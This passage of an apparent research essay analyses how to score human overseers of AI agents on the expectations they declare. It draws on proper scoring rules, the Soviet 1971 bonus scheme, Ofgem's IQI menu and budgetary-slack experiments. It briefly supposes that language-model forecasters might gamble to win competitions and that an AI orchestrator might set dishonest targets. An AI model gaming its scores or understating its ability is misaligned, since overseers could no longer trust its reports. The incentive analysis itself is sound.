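If Ines declares an honest distribution, her expected CRPS penalty is about 6.7 checks. Karl's agent is worse but no less predictable, so his expected penalty is also 6.7. If Ines understated her agent's ability by declaring Karl's distribution, from 40 to 80, her expected penalty would rise to 15. CRPS therefore removes the reward for setting a low target, which is probably the most useful result here for employers whose agents produce numerical results.

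The method does not remove the advantage of predictable work. An overseer whose agent always passes between 75 and 85 checks would expect a CRPS of only 1.7. The method also depends on someone else choosing the tests. An overseer who writes the acceptance criteria can make them all trivial, and can then easily give an accurate distribution over the number met.

### Comparing overseers with a reference forecaster

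One way to allow for easy events is to measure how much the overseer improves on a simple alternative. Meteorologists call this a skill score. For the Brier score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference forecaster's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does only as well as the reference forecast has a skill of 0. The usual reference forecast is the overall success rate, used for every case. Against this reference, the discerning overseer has a skill of 0.29, and the colleague who predicts that files will open has none.

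An overseer who picks the events can beat that reference by mixing near-certain successes with near-certain failures. Suppose half the declared expectations have a 98% chance of being met and half have a 2% chance. The overall success rate is 50%, so the reference forecasts 50% every time and scores 0.25. An overseer who forecasts 98% and 2% has an expected score of 0.0196, which gives a skill score of 0.92, even though anyone who read the list could have made the same forecasts.

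Siegert considers the overall rate a poor reference in many cases, because it leaves out patterns that a simple forecast could use. In a set of European summer temperature forecasts, the average CRPS was 0.138 degrees. Forecasts based only on the historical distribution scored 0.22, and those that also used the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18. Using the second reference instead of the first cuts the apparent skill from more than a third to less than a quarter.

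Dividing by the reference score creates another problem. Gneiting and Raftery show that the resulting skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, Murphy found that the gain from hedging becomes negligible over a large number of independent forecasts, but an overseer may have only a few dozen jobs. Subtraction is safer because, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, subtracting a term that depends only on the outcome and other people's forecasts preserves the incentive to be honest.

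Several recent evaluations compare forecasts with a reference for each question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the systems that answered the question, to remove the effect of which questions each system got. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the market price as the reference for questions from prediction markets.

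If the overseer honestly states *p* and the reference forecaster states *r*, the overseer's expected advantage is (*r* − *p*)², because the *p*(1 − *p*) term appears in both scores and cancels. Scoring against a reference improves on the plain Brier score because a trivial expectation gives the overseer no advantage if the reference forecaster also recognises it as trivial.

However, an overseer can now gain by choosing events that outsiders misjudge. Suppose Ines has noticed that her agent always ends its reports with a table. An outsider might give that a 50% chance, so declaring it would earn her an expected advantage of 0.25, the most she could get against a reference of 50%. But an important expectation on which everyone agrees would earn her nothing. She would also have a reason to keep what she knows about the agent to herself. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same disincentive to share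 information in forecasting tournaments, and warn that forecasters could create puppet accounts to make the comparison group look worse.

Adding up the advantages instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions where the gain is small, and it also encourages people to answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that when the score is relative to the average of the other forecasters' scores, copying the average forecast is at least as good as leaving a question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about it.

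### Rewarding only the top scorer

Rewarding only the best scorer can break a proper rule even when everyone forecasts the same events.

Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever has the better score. One believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 0.9 chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score but, by her own estimate, quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

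Some competitors do think this way. The winner of a 2017 competition to forecast college basketball games, run by the data science company Kaggle, told the company that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Forecasters can also gamble on one uncertainty that affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that makes forecasts for 2025 before the 2024 US presidential election. An honest system would average over both possible winners, while one that assumed a particular winner would do very well or very badly on many questions at once. Among many systems with different biases, the top scorer is likely to be one whose assumption happened to be right. Overseers might gamble in the same way on whether a new model is better than the old one. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters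 over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to guess right in all of them. They say it is unclear whether current language models use such strategies.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best policy in every case. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with their score relative to the other forecasters. One version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, this version encourages honesty and becomes almost certain to pick the most accurate forecaster as the number of events grows. It requires every competitor to forecast the same events, so it would not work for overseers who each declare their own expectations.

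## Theory: rewards that rise with the declared target

A match rate doesn't reward a demanding target, so an employer could add a payment that grows with the target. That payment alone would be no better, because Ines would promise 100 passed checks before every job. She also has to lose more by breaking a promise than she gained by making it. The Soviet Union introduced a bonus scheme like this in 1971, and Weitzman worked out which targets a sensible manager would choose under it.

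The scheme had three stages. Planners first gave a factory a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it. The factory could then choose a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus rose or fell by β for each unit of difference. After production, the factory received α for each unit above its chosen target or lost γ for each unit below it. If Ines declares *t* and her agent passes *y* checks, her pay under the same scheme is a constant plus:

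β*t* + α(*y* − *t*), if *y* is at least *t*

β*t* − γ(*t* − *y*), if *y* is less than *t*

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. An extra check must earn more if Ines promised it (β) than if she did not (α), and the penalty for a missing check (γ) must be larger than what she earned by promising it. If α were larger than β, she would do best by promising as little as possible and collecting the reward for the surplus. If β were larger than γ, she would promise the maximum every time and accept the penalty. When α < β < γ, an overseer who knew the result in advance would declare exactly that result.

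### The best target under uncertainty

Suppose Ines considers raising her target by one check. If the agent reaches the higher target, she gains β − α, because a check that would have earned α as surplus now earns β. If the agent falls short, she loses γ − β. She should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

P(*y* ≥ *t*) × (β − α) = P(*y* < *t*) × (γ − β)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this rearranges to:

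P(*y* ≥ *t*) = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

Soviet standards required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. With α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3, the best target is the one the agent has a 50% chance of reaching. Ines's agent passes between 60 and 100 checks, so she declares 80. Leaving out the constant, she expects 80 points for the target, plus 3.5 for surpluses, minus 6.5 for shortfalls, for a total of 77. If she declared 60, she would expect only 74. Karl, whose agent passes between 40 and 80, declares 60 and expects 57. Both overseers now have a match rate of 50%, and Ines expects 20 points more than Karl because her agent passes 20 more checks on average.

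If the employer raises γ to 3.7, the best target becomes one that the agent has a 90% chance of reaching, and Ines declares 64. Her beliefs and her agent haven't changed, but her match rate rises from 50% to 90% because the employer now penalizes shortfalls more heavily. A high match rate may therefore be what the scheme's designer intended. The employer can also compare Ines's record with the match rate the formula predicts. If the coefficients imply 50% and she matches 95% of the time over many jobs, something other than the bonus is affecting her targets or her results.

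Weitzman's rule was to set the coefficients in proportion to the value of an extra unit promised in advance (β), the value of an extra unit that nobody expected (α), and the loss from an unexpected shortfall of one unit (γ). If another team is waiting for Ines's agent to finish, a shortfall does a lot of harm, so cautious targets make sense. Weitzman saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the numbers.

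The incentive to be honest is fairly weak, though. With γ at 1.3, Ines loses only 3 of 77 points by declaring 60 instead of 80. With γ at 3.7, she loses only 0.6 by declaring 60 instead of 64, and she might well accept that to avoid ever explaining a miss to her boss. The employer can strengthen the incentive by moving the coefficients further apart. Setting α at 0.1 and γ at 1.9 keeps the best target at 80 and raises the loss from declaring 60 to 9 points, but Ines then has little reason to let the agent continue once it has reached the target.

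### The bonus is also a forecast score

Ines's pay can be written another way. Leaving out the constant again, it equals β*y* minus a penalty, which is:

(β − α)(*y* − *t*), if *y* is at least *t*

(γ − β)(*t* − *y*), if *y* is less than *t*

Forecasters call this penalty the quantile score, or pinball loss. A quantile is a figure that the result has a stated chance of falling below, such as the median at 50%. Gneiting notes that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the quantile that matches the two weights. The best report is the median (the earlier 80) when the weights are 0.3 and 0.3, and the 10% quantile (the earlier 64) when they are 0.3 and 2.7.

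The Soviet scheme gives Ines points for every check her agent passes, then subtracts a penalty based on how well her target predicted the result. She expects 80 points for the agent's work whether she sets the target at 80 or 60, but she expects a penalty of 3 at 80 and 6 at 60. The interval score belongs to the same family, since for a 90% range it is 20 times the sum of the quantile scores at 5% and 95%.

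Economists and forecasters arrived at the same mathematics. *Eliciting Production Possibilities from a Well-Informed Manager* (Thomson, 1978) considers a planning authority that wants to know how much a firm can produce with a given probability. It characterises all the bonus schemes under which the manager does best by answering truthfully. Gneiting credits Thomson and a later author, Saerens, with the corresponding result for forecast scores. Under that result, the designer can measure the gap between *y* and *t* on any increasing scale. An employer who cares most about the last ten checks could therefore give them more weight without making it profitable to lie.

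*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with business data, uses this freedom. It scores each agent's quantile forecasts on a scale that is roughly linear near a reference value and logarithmic further out, which limits the effect of one very large miss. It also sets a floor of zero on an agent's average forecasting score in each setting, and in one group of settings this floor applied to eight of the fourteen models. The floor departs from strict propriety, but *Argo-Bench* reports that the measured distortion was small. A bonus that cannot fall below zero has the same flaw. Once Ines has lost her whole bonus, a larger shortfall costs her nothing, so an overseer who expects to end up near zero has a reason to gamble on a high target.

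### Risk, effort and changing terms

The formula assumes that Ines cares only about her average pay. Weitzman shows that a risk-averse manager chooses a target with at least the calculated chance of success, and usually a higher one. With the 0.7, 1 and 1.3 coefficients, if the agent passes only 60 checks, Ines gets 54 points if she declared 80 and 60 points if she declared 60. An overseer who thought only about this worst case would declare 60 and match every time. Paying the bonus on the total over many jobs would help, because good and bad luck would partly cancel out.

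Effort has the opposite effect. Suppose Ines can rescue a weak result by fixing the agent's mistakes in the evening, and each extra check takes effort she values at 1.3 points. If γ is 3.7, she would rather do the work than accept the penalty. Weitzman shows that she should then choose her target as if γ were 1.3. She declares 80 instead of 64 and brings every weaker result up to 80. Her match rate of 100% would come from hard work on a demanding target, though the same rate would be suspicious in an overseer who only forecasts.

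The scheme is more vulnerable to changes in its terms. Ines's planned bonus is calculated from the employer's tentative target, so she loses β for each check added to that target. If the employer sets the next tentative target at today's result, a surplus check earns her 0.7 points now but reduces her bonus on the next job by 1 point. This brings back the ratchet effect and gives her a reason to stop the agent early. Five-year terms should have limited this problem, but Weitzman did not know whether Soviet planners were keeping to them. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet effect for the scheme's failure in practice, but the slides are thin evidence of what Soviet managers did.

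According to Freixas and colleagues, Holmstrom showed that revising the scheme is generally better than fixing its terms permanently, despite the ratchet effect, if the planner commits to the revision procedure in advance. They cite the 1979 version of his *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* (1982). They also found that without such a commitment, firms may still hide their ability under the 1971 scheme.

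They also asked when a declared target is worth paying for at all. In a one-period version of their model, with two types of firm and a known product price, the best scheme of the new Soviet type does no better than the best of the old type. The declaration may help when the planner can act on it, for instance by looking for another supplier before a shortage arrives. Weitzman similarly conceded that pay could depend on output alone if nobody needed to coordinate. An employer who will never look at Ines's declaration could pay her for each check the agent passes.

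### Lists of criteria and easy tests

To apply the formula, an employer needs a result and a target on the same scale. Many expectations for AI agents are lists of criteria, such as "the file opens", "it has a price column" and "the prices are correct". If the employer simply counts these, Ines earns β for each one she promises, so she can raise her pay by adding trivial ones.

The scheme can handle a list of criteria if someone other than Ines writes and weights them, perhaps giving 1 to a file that opens and 20 to correct prices. Ines declares which criteria the agent will meet. For a criterion with weight *w*, she earns β*w* if she declares it and the agent meets it, and loses (γ − β)*w* if she declares it and the agent fails. If the agent meets a criterion she didn't declare, she earns α*w*. She should declare a criterion when its chance of success is above (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α), the same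 threshold as before. With the Soviet minimum gaps, she declares every criterion the agent is more likely than not to meet. If γ is 3.7, she declares only those she is at least 90% sure the agent will meet.

The weights are an external standard, and whoever sets them has to understand the work. The weights also have to cover everything that matters. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's (1991) model, paying more for one task draws some of a worker's attention away from the others, and the best contract can be a fixed wage. If readable code carries no weight, Ines has no financial reason to check for it.

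The same problem arises with numerical results when the overseer chooses the test. An agent that passes 95 trivial checks earns Ines more than one that passes 80 hard ones. A tentative target that reflected each test's difficulty would correct this, but the employer would have to judge that difficulty without relying on Ines.

### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a scheme similar to the Soviet one for gas and electricity networks. It decides how much the network companies may recover from customers, relying partly on the companies' own forecasts of their spending needs. A company can set itself an easy expectation by exaggerating its forecast, then get a larger allowance, spend less and keep part of the difference.

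Ofgem called its remedy the Information Quality Incentive (IQI). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) hears appeals against Ofgem's decisions, and its *British Gas Trading Limited* explains how the IQI worked for electricity companies. Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending. It then set the company's allowance as a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on Ofgem's estimate and 25% on the company's forecast. Companies with lower forecasts kept a larger share of any underspend and bore a larger share of any overspend. That share ranged from 45% to 65%. An upfront reward or penalty offset the advantage of inflating the forecast.

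The table shows the results for a company that expects to spend exactly what Ofgem estimates and then does. The amounts are in £ million per £100 million of estimated spending, and rounding affects some totals.

| Forecast, as % of Ofgem's estimate | Gain without the upfront payment | Upfront payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
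| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The upfront payment makes the honest forecast the company's best choice. Without it, the company would do best by forecasting 130. Once a company had chosen its forecast, its reward fell by the same amount for every extra pound it spent, with no jump or kink at the forecast. Economists call this a menu of linear contracts. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) compares such a menu with a well-known bonus for salespeople who forecast their own sales. The best forecast under a menu like Ofgem's is the average that the company expects, whereas the best forecast under the Soviet scheme is a quantile that the designer chooses.

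Like the Soviet coefficients, the IQI penalised moderate exaggeration too lightly. The company in the table lost about £0.2 million if its forecast was 10 points too high. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives an example from the gas distribution version of the menu, in which a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million of a possible £12.4 million.

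Companies had much more to gain from raising Ofgem's own estimate than from forecasting accurately. In the menu used for electricity companies, an honest company earned about £4.8 million if it spent 5% less than the estimate and £1.7 million if it spent exactly the estimate. Persuading Ofgem to raise its estimate by 5% could therefore earn a company roughly £3 million, while a forecast 5 points too high cost it about £0.1 million. The menu guarantees honesty only if the company cannot influence the estimate, and Ofgem later listed sensitivity to companies' influence among the problems to fix.

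The IQI's record is disappointing but hard to interpret. Electricity companies underspent their investment allowances by 18% in the first two years, which the consultancy Frontier Economics took as a sign that the incentive had not fully worked. In *IQI Reviewed*, a reply commissioned by the network company EDF Energy, Shuttleworth (2008) objected that two years were too few to judge a five-year allowance and that companies may have needed time to build up their spending. Shuttleworth also argued that underspending could not prove deliberate over-forecasting, because the IQI did not reward over-forecasting. This argument is weaker because it assumes that the companies responded to the incentive, which was the point in dispute.

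Frontier had also suggested that risk-averse companies would forecast high as cheap insurance. Shuttleworth simulated this and found that even a highly risk-averse company facing uncertainty of plus or minus 40 percentage points would raise its forecast by only two or three points. If that is right, risk aversion explains little of the gap.

More than halfway through a later round of price controls, Ofgem found that companies in three sectors had systematically forecast higher spending than they now expected, by as much as 23% in one group. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could be real efficiency. The companies kept a share of any savings, so they had a reason to cut costs even after an honest forecast.

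Ofgem also changed the terms after the electricity companies had submitted their plans. All five company groups that went through the menu had submitted forecasts 3.8% to 13.4% above Ofgem's final estimates, so none would have earned a reward under the original terms. Ofgem moved the break-even point from 100% of its estimate to 102.9%, which reduced the penalties and cost customers about £290 million. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed. It argued that the change could not improve plans already written and would lead companies to expect leniency next time. According to *Electricity distribution*, an account of the case by the economics consultancy Oxera, the CMA partly upheld this ground and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

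In 2018 Ofgem considered a steeper version of the menu, under which the company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have lost £2 million instead of £0.3 million. It also considered the method used by Ofwat, the water regulator, which gives companies better sharing terms for lower forecasts. In Ofgem's published example, the lowest forecast pays at least as well as any other, whatever the company spends. A company would therefore have a reason to forecast low even if it expected to spend more, which is the reverse of the match rate's problem. The main restraint is the company's fear that the regulator will use a low forecast to cut its allowance.

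Utility Week, a trade magazine, reported that Ofgem planned to drop the IQI for the following round. Oxera (2025) says that Ofgem's present Business Plan Incentive rewards companies for high-quality, credible and efficient plans, and that Ofgem assesses some costs by comparing companies and others case by case. A company's reward now depends heavily on how well Ofgem can judge a plan for itself.

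## Laboratory experiments: people paid to meet budgets they set themselves

When a network company spent less than it had forecast, Ofgem could not tell how much of the gap came from an exaggerated forecast and how much from real savings. Experimenters, by contrast, can measure what people are able to produce before those people set a target. They can also assign pay schemes at random, so a difference in targets between groups most likely comes from the pay. Accounting researchers have run experiments like this since at least the 1980s to study employees who help to set their own budgets. In most of these experiments, a budget is a target for output.

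### The standard experiment

Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, ran a typical version with 52 accounting students. Each student used a decoding key to turn two-digit numbers into letters on a computer, and every six correct letters made one unit. After two practice periods, the students worked for five three-minute periods, entering a forecast and a budget before each one. They earned $1.35 per period, plus five cents for every unit above the budget they had chosen.

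By the last period, the average student produced about 15 units. A student who produced 15 would earn $1.35 with a budget of 15, $1.65 with a budget of 9, and $2.10 with a budget of zero. Stevens told the students that their imaginary employer wanted budgets to equal forecasts, but that they could choose any level. Afterwards they mostly agreed that the pay scheme would motivate a worker to budget below the forecast (an average of 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also agreed that the truthful budget would have been the forecast (6.0).

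Stevens measured slack as a share of what the student could be expected to produce:

slack = (expected output − budget) ÷ expected output

Expected output was the student's average over the previous two periods, so someone who had averaged 15 and budgeted 9 had 40% slack. Students also forecast their own output, but they were paid nothing for accuracy, and some forecasts were far from what the student then produced. Using the forecasts instead made no real difference to the results.

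Stevens's students gained five cents for every unit they cut from their target, all the way down to zero, whereas an overseer scored on matches has no reason to lower the target further once a match is certain. Most of the experiments on output budgets used similar pay, which researchers call slack-inducing. It gives people a stronger reason to set extremely low targets than a match rate would, so the amounts of slack in these experiments don't carry over directly to match rates.

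### People take less slack than they could

A student who cared only about money would have set a budget of zero, which is 100% slack. Slack averaged 41% in the last period. Stevens describes an earlier experiment by Waller in which people set their budgets at an average of 80% of their estimated performance, even though a budget of zero would have paid the most.

Presslee (2013), in *The Effects of Reward Type and Relative Performance Information on Budget Slack*, raised the financial cost of honesty. 166 Canadian undergraduates filled orders at a virtual concession stand in two-minute rounds. They earned no wage for the main rounds, only a dollar (or its equivalent) for each order above their own target in one randomly drawn round. A fully honest target therefore left them with little more than their practice earnings. The students completed about 18 orders in the last practice round and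 set targets about 9 orders below that in the last two paid rounds, so they still took only about half of the available slack.

People also hold back from lying in much simpler settings. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In the best-known version, people roll a die in private and earn money according to the number they report. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This held when the stakes were 500 times higher and when people reported up to 50 times, so low stakes are unlikely to be the only reason students are honest.

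The budgeting experiments show less restraint than that. One possible reason is that setting a low target isn't plainly lying, unlike reporting a six after rolling a two. Restraint may also fade faster. Average slack in Presslee's experiment rose from 6.8 orders in the first paid round to 8.7 and then 9.5. The experiment itself may have caused part of the rise, because the students were assured after the first round that nobody would detect or punish slack. Stevens's students also still seemed to be learning in the fifth period, although the changes between periods were not statistically significant.

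Researchers in this field usually treat the limited slack in these budgets as good news about human honesty. I think it is still a problem for a match rate, because a little slack can raise the rate a lot.

Ines's agent passes between 60 and 100 checks, with an average of 80. If she lowered her target to 80% of that average, as Waller's participants did, she would declare 64 and match 90% of the time. If she lowered it as much as Stevens's students did, she would declare 47 and match every time. She might not go that low, since going below 60 gains her nothing, but moderately dishonest targets are enough to make a match rate almost uninformative.

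### Being seen, and feeling dishonest

Stevens also varied what the manager, played by the experimenter, could see.

| What the manager saw | Average slack | Concern for reputation (1 to 7) | Ethical concern (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and past output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Budget only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Neither | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Students cared less about what the manager thought when the manager could see less, but their ethical concern hardly changed. Slack was highest when the manager saw nothing. Oddly, slack was higher when the manager saw past output than when the manager saw only the budget, but with 17 students in each of those groups, this could easily be chance. Only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically significant.

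Students who reported stronger concerns of either kind left less slack. But they answered these questions after the task, and someone who has just left a lot of slack has a motive to say that slack is fine. The students' sense of responsibility was measured by a personality questionnaire the day before, which avoids this problem. Among the 18 students whose manager saw nothing, those with a stronger sense of responsibility left less slack, though the link was weak across all 52 students.

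People can create budgetary slack even if they disapprove of it. In *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, Hobson, Mellon and Stevens found that participants whose pay encouraged slack built relatively high slack into their budgets, then on average judged significant slack to be unethical.

The wording of the request can also matter. *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) describes an experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young in which a subordinate privately learned what a project would cost, asked a superior for funding and kept any excess. The easy expectation here is an inflated cost, as it was for Ofgem's companies. When the superior could not refuse, subordinates who had to state the cost as a fact claimed less excess than those who only proposed how to divide the project's earnings. The wording made no difference when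 the superior could refuse, apparently because subordinates saw the exchange as a negotiation.

Douthit and Stevens suspected that this result depended on subordinates knowing how much the superior would earn, which drew their attention to a fair split. When they kept the superior's pay private, as it usually is in companies, requiring a factual statement strongly reduced slack even though the superior could refuse. The effect was only marginally significant when the superior's pay was public. In a second experiment, superiors also chose the subordinate's salary. Higher salaries reduced slack, but by less than the raises cost.

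An employer could easily apply the idea by asking Ines to complete the sentence "The agent will most likely pass ___ checks" instead of asking for a target. This might make her more honest or only more anxious to look honest, and Douthit and Stevens don't try to separate the two effects. An overseer who mainly wants to look honest will probably be less careful when the employer can't judge the figure.

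### Changing the pay or setting a floor

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative Budgeting*, compared slack-inducing pay with a "truth-inducing" scheme of the kind Weitzman analysed, in which pay rises with the declared target. They also varied whether the superior knew what the subordinate could do. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior didn't know, but did not differ significantly between the schemes when the superior did. The formula therefore seems most useful when an overseer knows much more about an agent than the employer does, which is also when a bare match rate is easiest to exploit.

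According to Stevens, Waller found that switching to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral people. This fits Weitzman's prediction that risk-averse managers will declare cautious targets even under a well-designed formula. Presslee adds that companies rarely use truth-inducing pay, probably because it is complicated and people dislike penalties.

A simpler way to reduce slack is to set a floor under each budget. Stevens reports that Chow, Cooper and Haddad did this in a 1991 experiment over several periods, basing the floor on past performance, and that it reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay. But a floor based on past results also gives people a reason to hold back output so that later floors stay low, which is known as the ratchet effect. The early budgeting experiments lasted at most three periods, which gave participants little time to learn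 to do this. Participants in the 1991 experiment also counted each other's output, so they may have felt watched.

Charness and colleagues found that competition for workers nearly removed the ratchet effect, but competition may not be a reliable remedy. In an experiment with a real work task, Cardella and Depew found that the effect returned when workers could communicate. Overseers in the same company can usually talk to one another, and could agree not to let their agents do too well.

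### When somebody can refuse the target

Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, put 96 MBA students into pairs of producers and managers. The producer proposed a budget, which the manager could see, and privately chose high or low effort. High effort cost the producer more but made a good result more likely. Each student played both roles over at least 40 periods, many more than in earlier experiments, so they had time to learn how the incentives worked.

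In some sessions the manager had to accept the budget, and in others the manager could reject it, which cut slack by about half. Managers had enough experience to recognise the remaining slack and could have tried to remove it. But those who allowed more slack expected more effort from their producers, and on average they got it. This exchange was stronger when pairs stayed together. It raised the managers' expected pay without lowering the producers'.

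An employer who approves overseers' expectations might face a similar choice. An overseer who resents a demanding target could put less effort into reading the agent's work, and the employer couldn't easily tell. But the managers in the experiment earned money from their producers' output, and an approver with no stake in the results would have less reason to refuse an easy target. Presslee's review of earlier work supports this concern with an experiment in which superiors tried harder to find and remove slack when they had a financial incentive to plan accurately.

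Schatzberg and Stevens found no significant link between a producer's ethical concerns and slack, although Stevens's earlier experiment had found one. They suggest that students who saw high slack while playing managers came to regard it as normal. If so, conscience may restrain experienced overseers less than it restrains students who are new to the task.

Stricter control of targets could also shift dishonesty from setting targets to reporting results. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon paid people to solve anagrams over seven rounds. Productivity was similar under target-based pay, piece rates and a tournament, but people under target-based pay claimed more words they hadn't earned. An overseer who can't lower the target may be tempted to report a near miss as a match, so somebody else should judge the result.

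Employers can also discourage low targets by using targets to allocate resources. Fisher and colleagues (2002), in *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation*, found that slack disappeared and effort and performance improved when superiors used budgets to allocate resources as well as to evaluate performance. Ines's employer might similarly give more computing power to overseers who declare higher expectations. But she might then exaggerate her expectations if she wanted the computing power more than the match.

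### Showing overseers each other's results

Studies of sharing results among colleagues appear to conflict. Fisher and colleagues found that showing people their co-workers' budgets and performance reduced slack when budgets did not determine resources. Presslee found more slack when results were shared. Students who learned how far the other two members of their group had beaten their targets set their own targets 10.0 orders below their ability, compared with 8.2 for students who didn't (a borderline result, p = 0.05).

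The difference may come from what people could see. People who see a colleague's budget and output can tell if the target was soft, and the colleague knows they can. Presslee's students saw only the margin, so they couldn't tell whether a colleague who was 12 orders over target had worked hard or set an easy target. Presslee argues that people tend to assume the target was easy because that excuses their own slack. A league table of match rates would show even less than Presslee's margins, since it leaves out both the targets and the size of the surplus. An employer who wants to publish something would probably do better to publish the declared expectations next to the results.

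Students who received the shared information did complete more orders, averaging 20.3 compared with 19.3 for the others. Presslee had also expected people with more slack to work less, because hard goals usually increase effort, but did not find this. The students earned a dollar for each extra order however low their target was. A match rate gives no credit for extra output, so an easy target could reduce effort more under that measure.

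Presslee also compared three kinds of reward of equal value. Slack averaged 10.0 orders for cash, 9.5 for gift cards and 8.0 for points that students could exchange for gift cards. Presslee concluded that points led to less slack, possibly because they are less exciting than money or gifts. But the overall test of reward type was not significant (p = 0.20), so this is weak evidence that overseers would be more honest if they competed for an abstract score.

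### Differences between people

The averages in these experiments don't show how much individuals differed. In every group and every period, some of Stevens's students took as much slack as possible and others took as little as possible. Presslee cites an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which 70% of people created some slack and the rest created none.

Random assignment spreads honest and dishonest people evenly across the groups, so experimenters can attribute a difference between groups to the pay scheme. Promotion by match rate would instead concentrate dishonest people among those promoted. None of these experiments had participants compete for jobs that way, so the average student may be more honest than the average overseer who has been promoted several times.

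Career concerns could also discourage people from setting soft targets. A manager known for soft targets may lose a raise or a job, while a student in an hour-long experiment loses nothing if the experimenter thinks badly of them. For this reason, Stevens expected reputation and ethics to restrain people more in real organisations. But a manager's reputation suffers only if bosses recognise soft targets, and bosses who look only at the match rate will not recognise them.

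An AI orchestrator might not have the scruples that held these students back. Developers can train a system to make honest statements, but the experiments tested only people, so they don't show how much reward such a system would give up to be honest.

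## Company records: management by objectives, bonus targets and earnings guidance

Company records show what happens when real bonuses and jobs depend on targets that managers often help to set. But researchers can't see what a manager privately expected, so they look for slack in the targets and results that companies disclose.

### Management by objectives

In *The Practice of Management* (1954), Peter Drucker proposed that managers should set goals for their own units, subject to a superior's approval, and answer for reaching them. This became known as management by objectives. *Management by Objectives: A Critique* summarises Drucker's view that a manager's authority rests on objective, measurable standards of performance. A match rate expresses much the same idea as a percentage. However, Drucker wanted the measurements to go to the managers themselves, so that they could correct their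 own work, and opposed using them to control managers from above, as an employer would by ranking overseers by match rate.

In *Management by Whose Objectives?* (1970), the psychologist Levinson criticised the appraisal systems that companies had built on management by objectives. Unit managers had to commit to goals they thought were unrealistic, and the obsession with numbers led companies to neglect quality. Such goals are the opposite of sandbagged targets, which are deliberately easy. Whether agreed goals are too hard or too easy probably depends on who has more bargaining power.

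### Jensen's case against paying for targets

The economist Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that paying managers to meet a target is harmful because they first bargain for a target they can easily reach, then do whatever it takes to reach it, even at the company's expense.

In one of Jensen's examples, a vice-president of sales at a large beverage company underpredicted demand to beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday. In another, managers at a heavy equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses. Finishing the machines in a Dutch warehouse cost more than finishing them at the factory. A third company, where bonuses depended on net income, hit its net income target five years in a row while missing its revenue and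 expense targets by at least 10%.

Superiors who expect managers to understate what they can achieve respond by overstating it. Neither side then has a reason to give an accurate figure, although other departments need one to plan their work.

Jensen blames the shape of the pay scheme. In a typical plan, a manager gets no bonus below 80% of the target, a rising bonus above that, and nothing extra beyond 120%. A manager just short of the 80% hurdle has a reason to pull sales forward from next year, while one far below it or already at the cap has a reason to delay sales until then. A match rate is more extreme because it gives the whole reward at a single point.

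Adding more steps to a bonus schedule doesn't stop people from timing sales around targets. In 2001 the car maker Chrysler paid its dealers no bonus if they sold less than about 75% of a monthly target, $150 per car from there up to 99%, $250 from 100% and $500 above 110%. Chrysler's sales fell 18% that April, while the industry's fell about 10%. Jensen suspects that dealers who were going to miss April's target saved sales for May, when they might earn the higher rate. One dealer said that those who were missing the target became cautious and ordered fewer cars.

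Jensen proposes linear pay, in which the bonus rises by the same amount for each unit of performance, regardless of the target. The company can still use budgets for planning, but it must also keep them out of promotion decisions. Resetting the pay line after a good year would bring back the ratchet effect, so Jensen suggests fixing the line several years ahead.

Linear pay removes the financial reason to lie about a target, but it doesn't reward accuracy. If Ines earned one point per passed check, a job with 95 passes would earn her 95 points whether she had declared 60 or 90. The bonus that Weitzman analysed does reward accuracy, and an employer who needs good forecasts might reasonably accept a pay rate that changes at the declared target.

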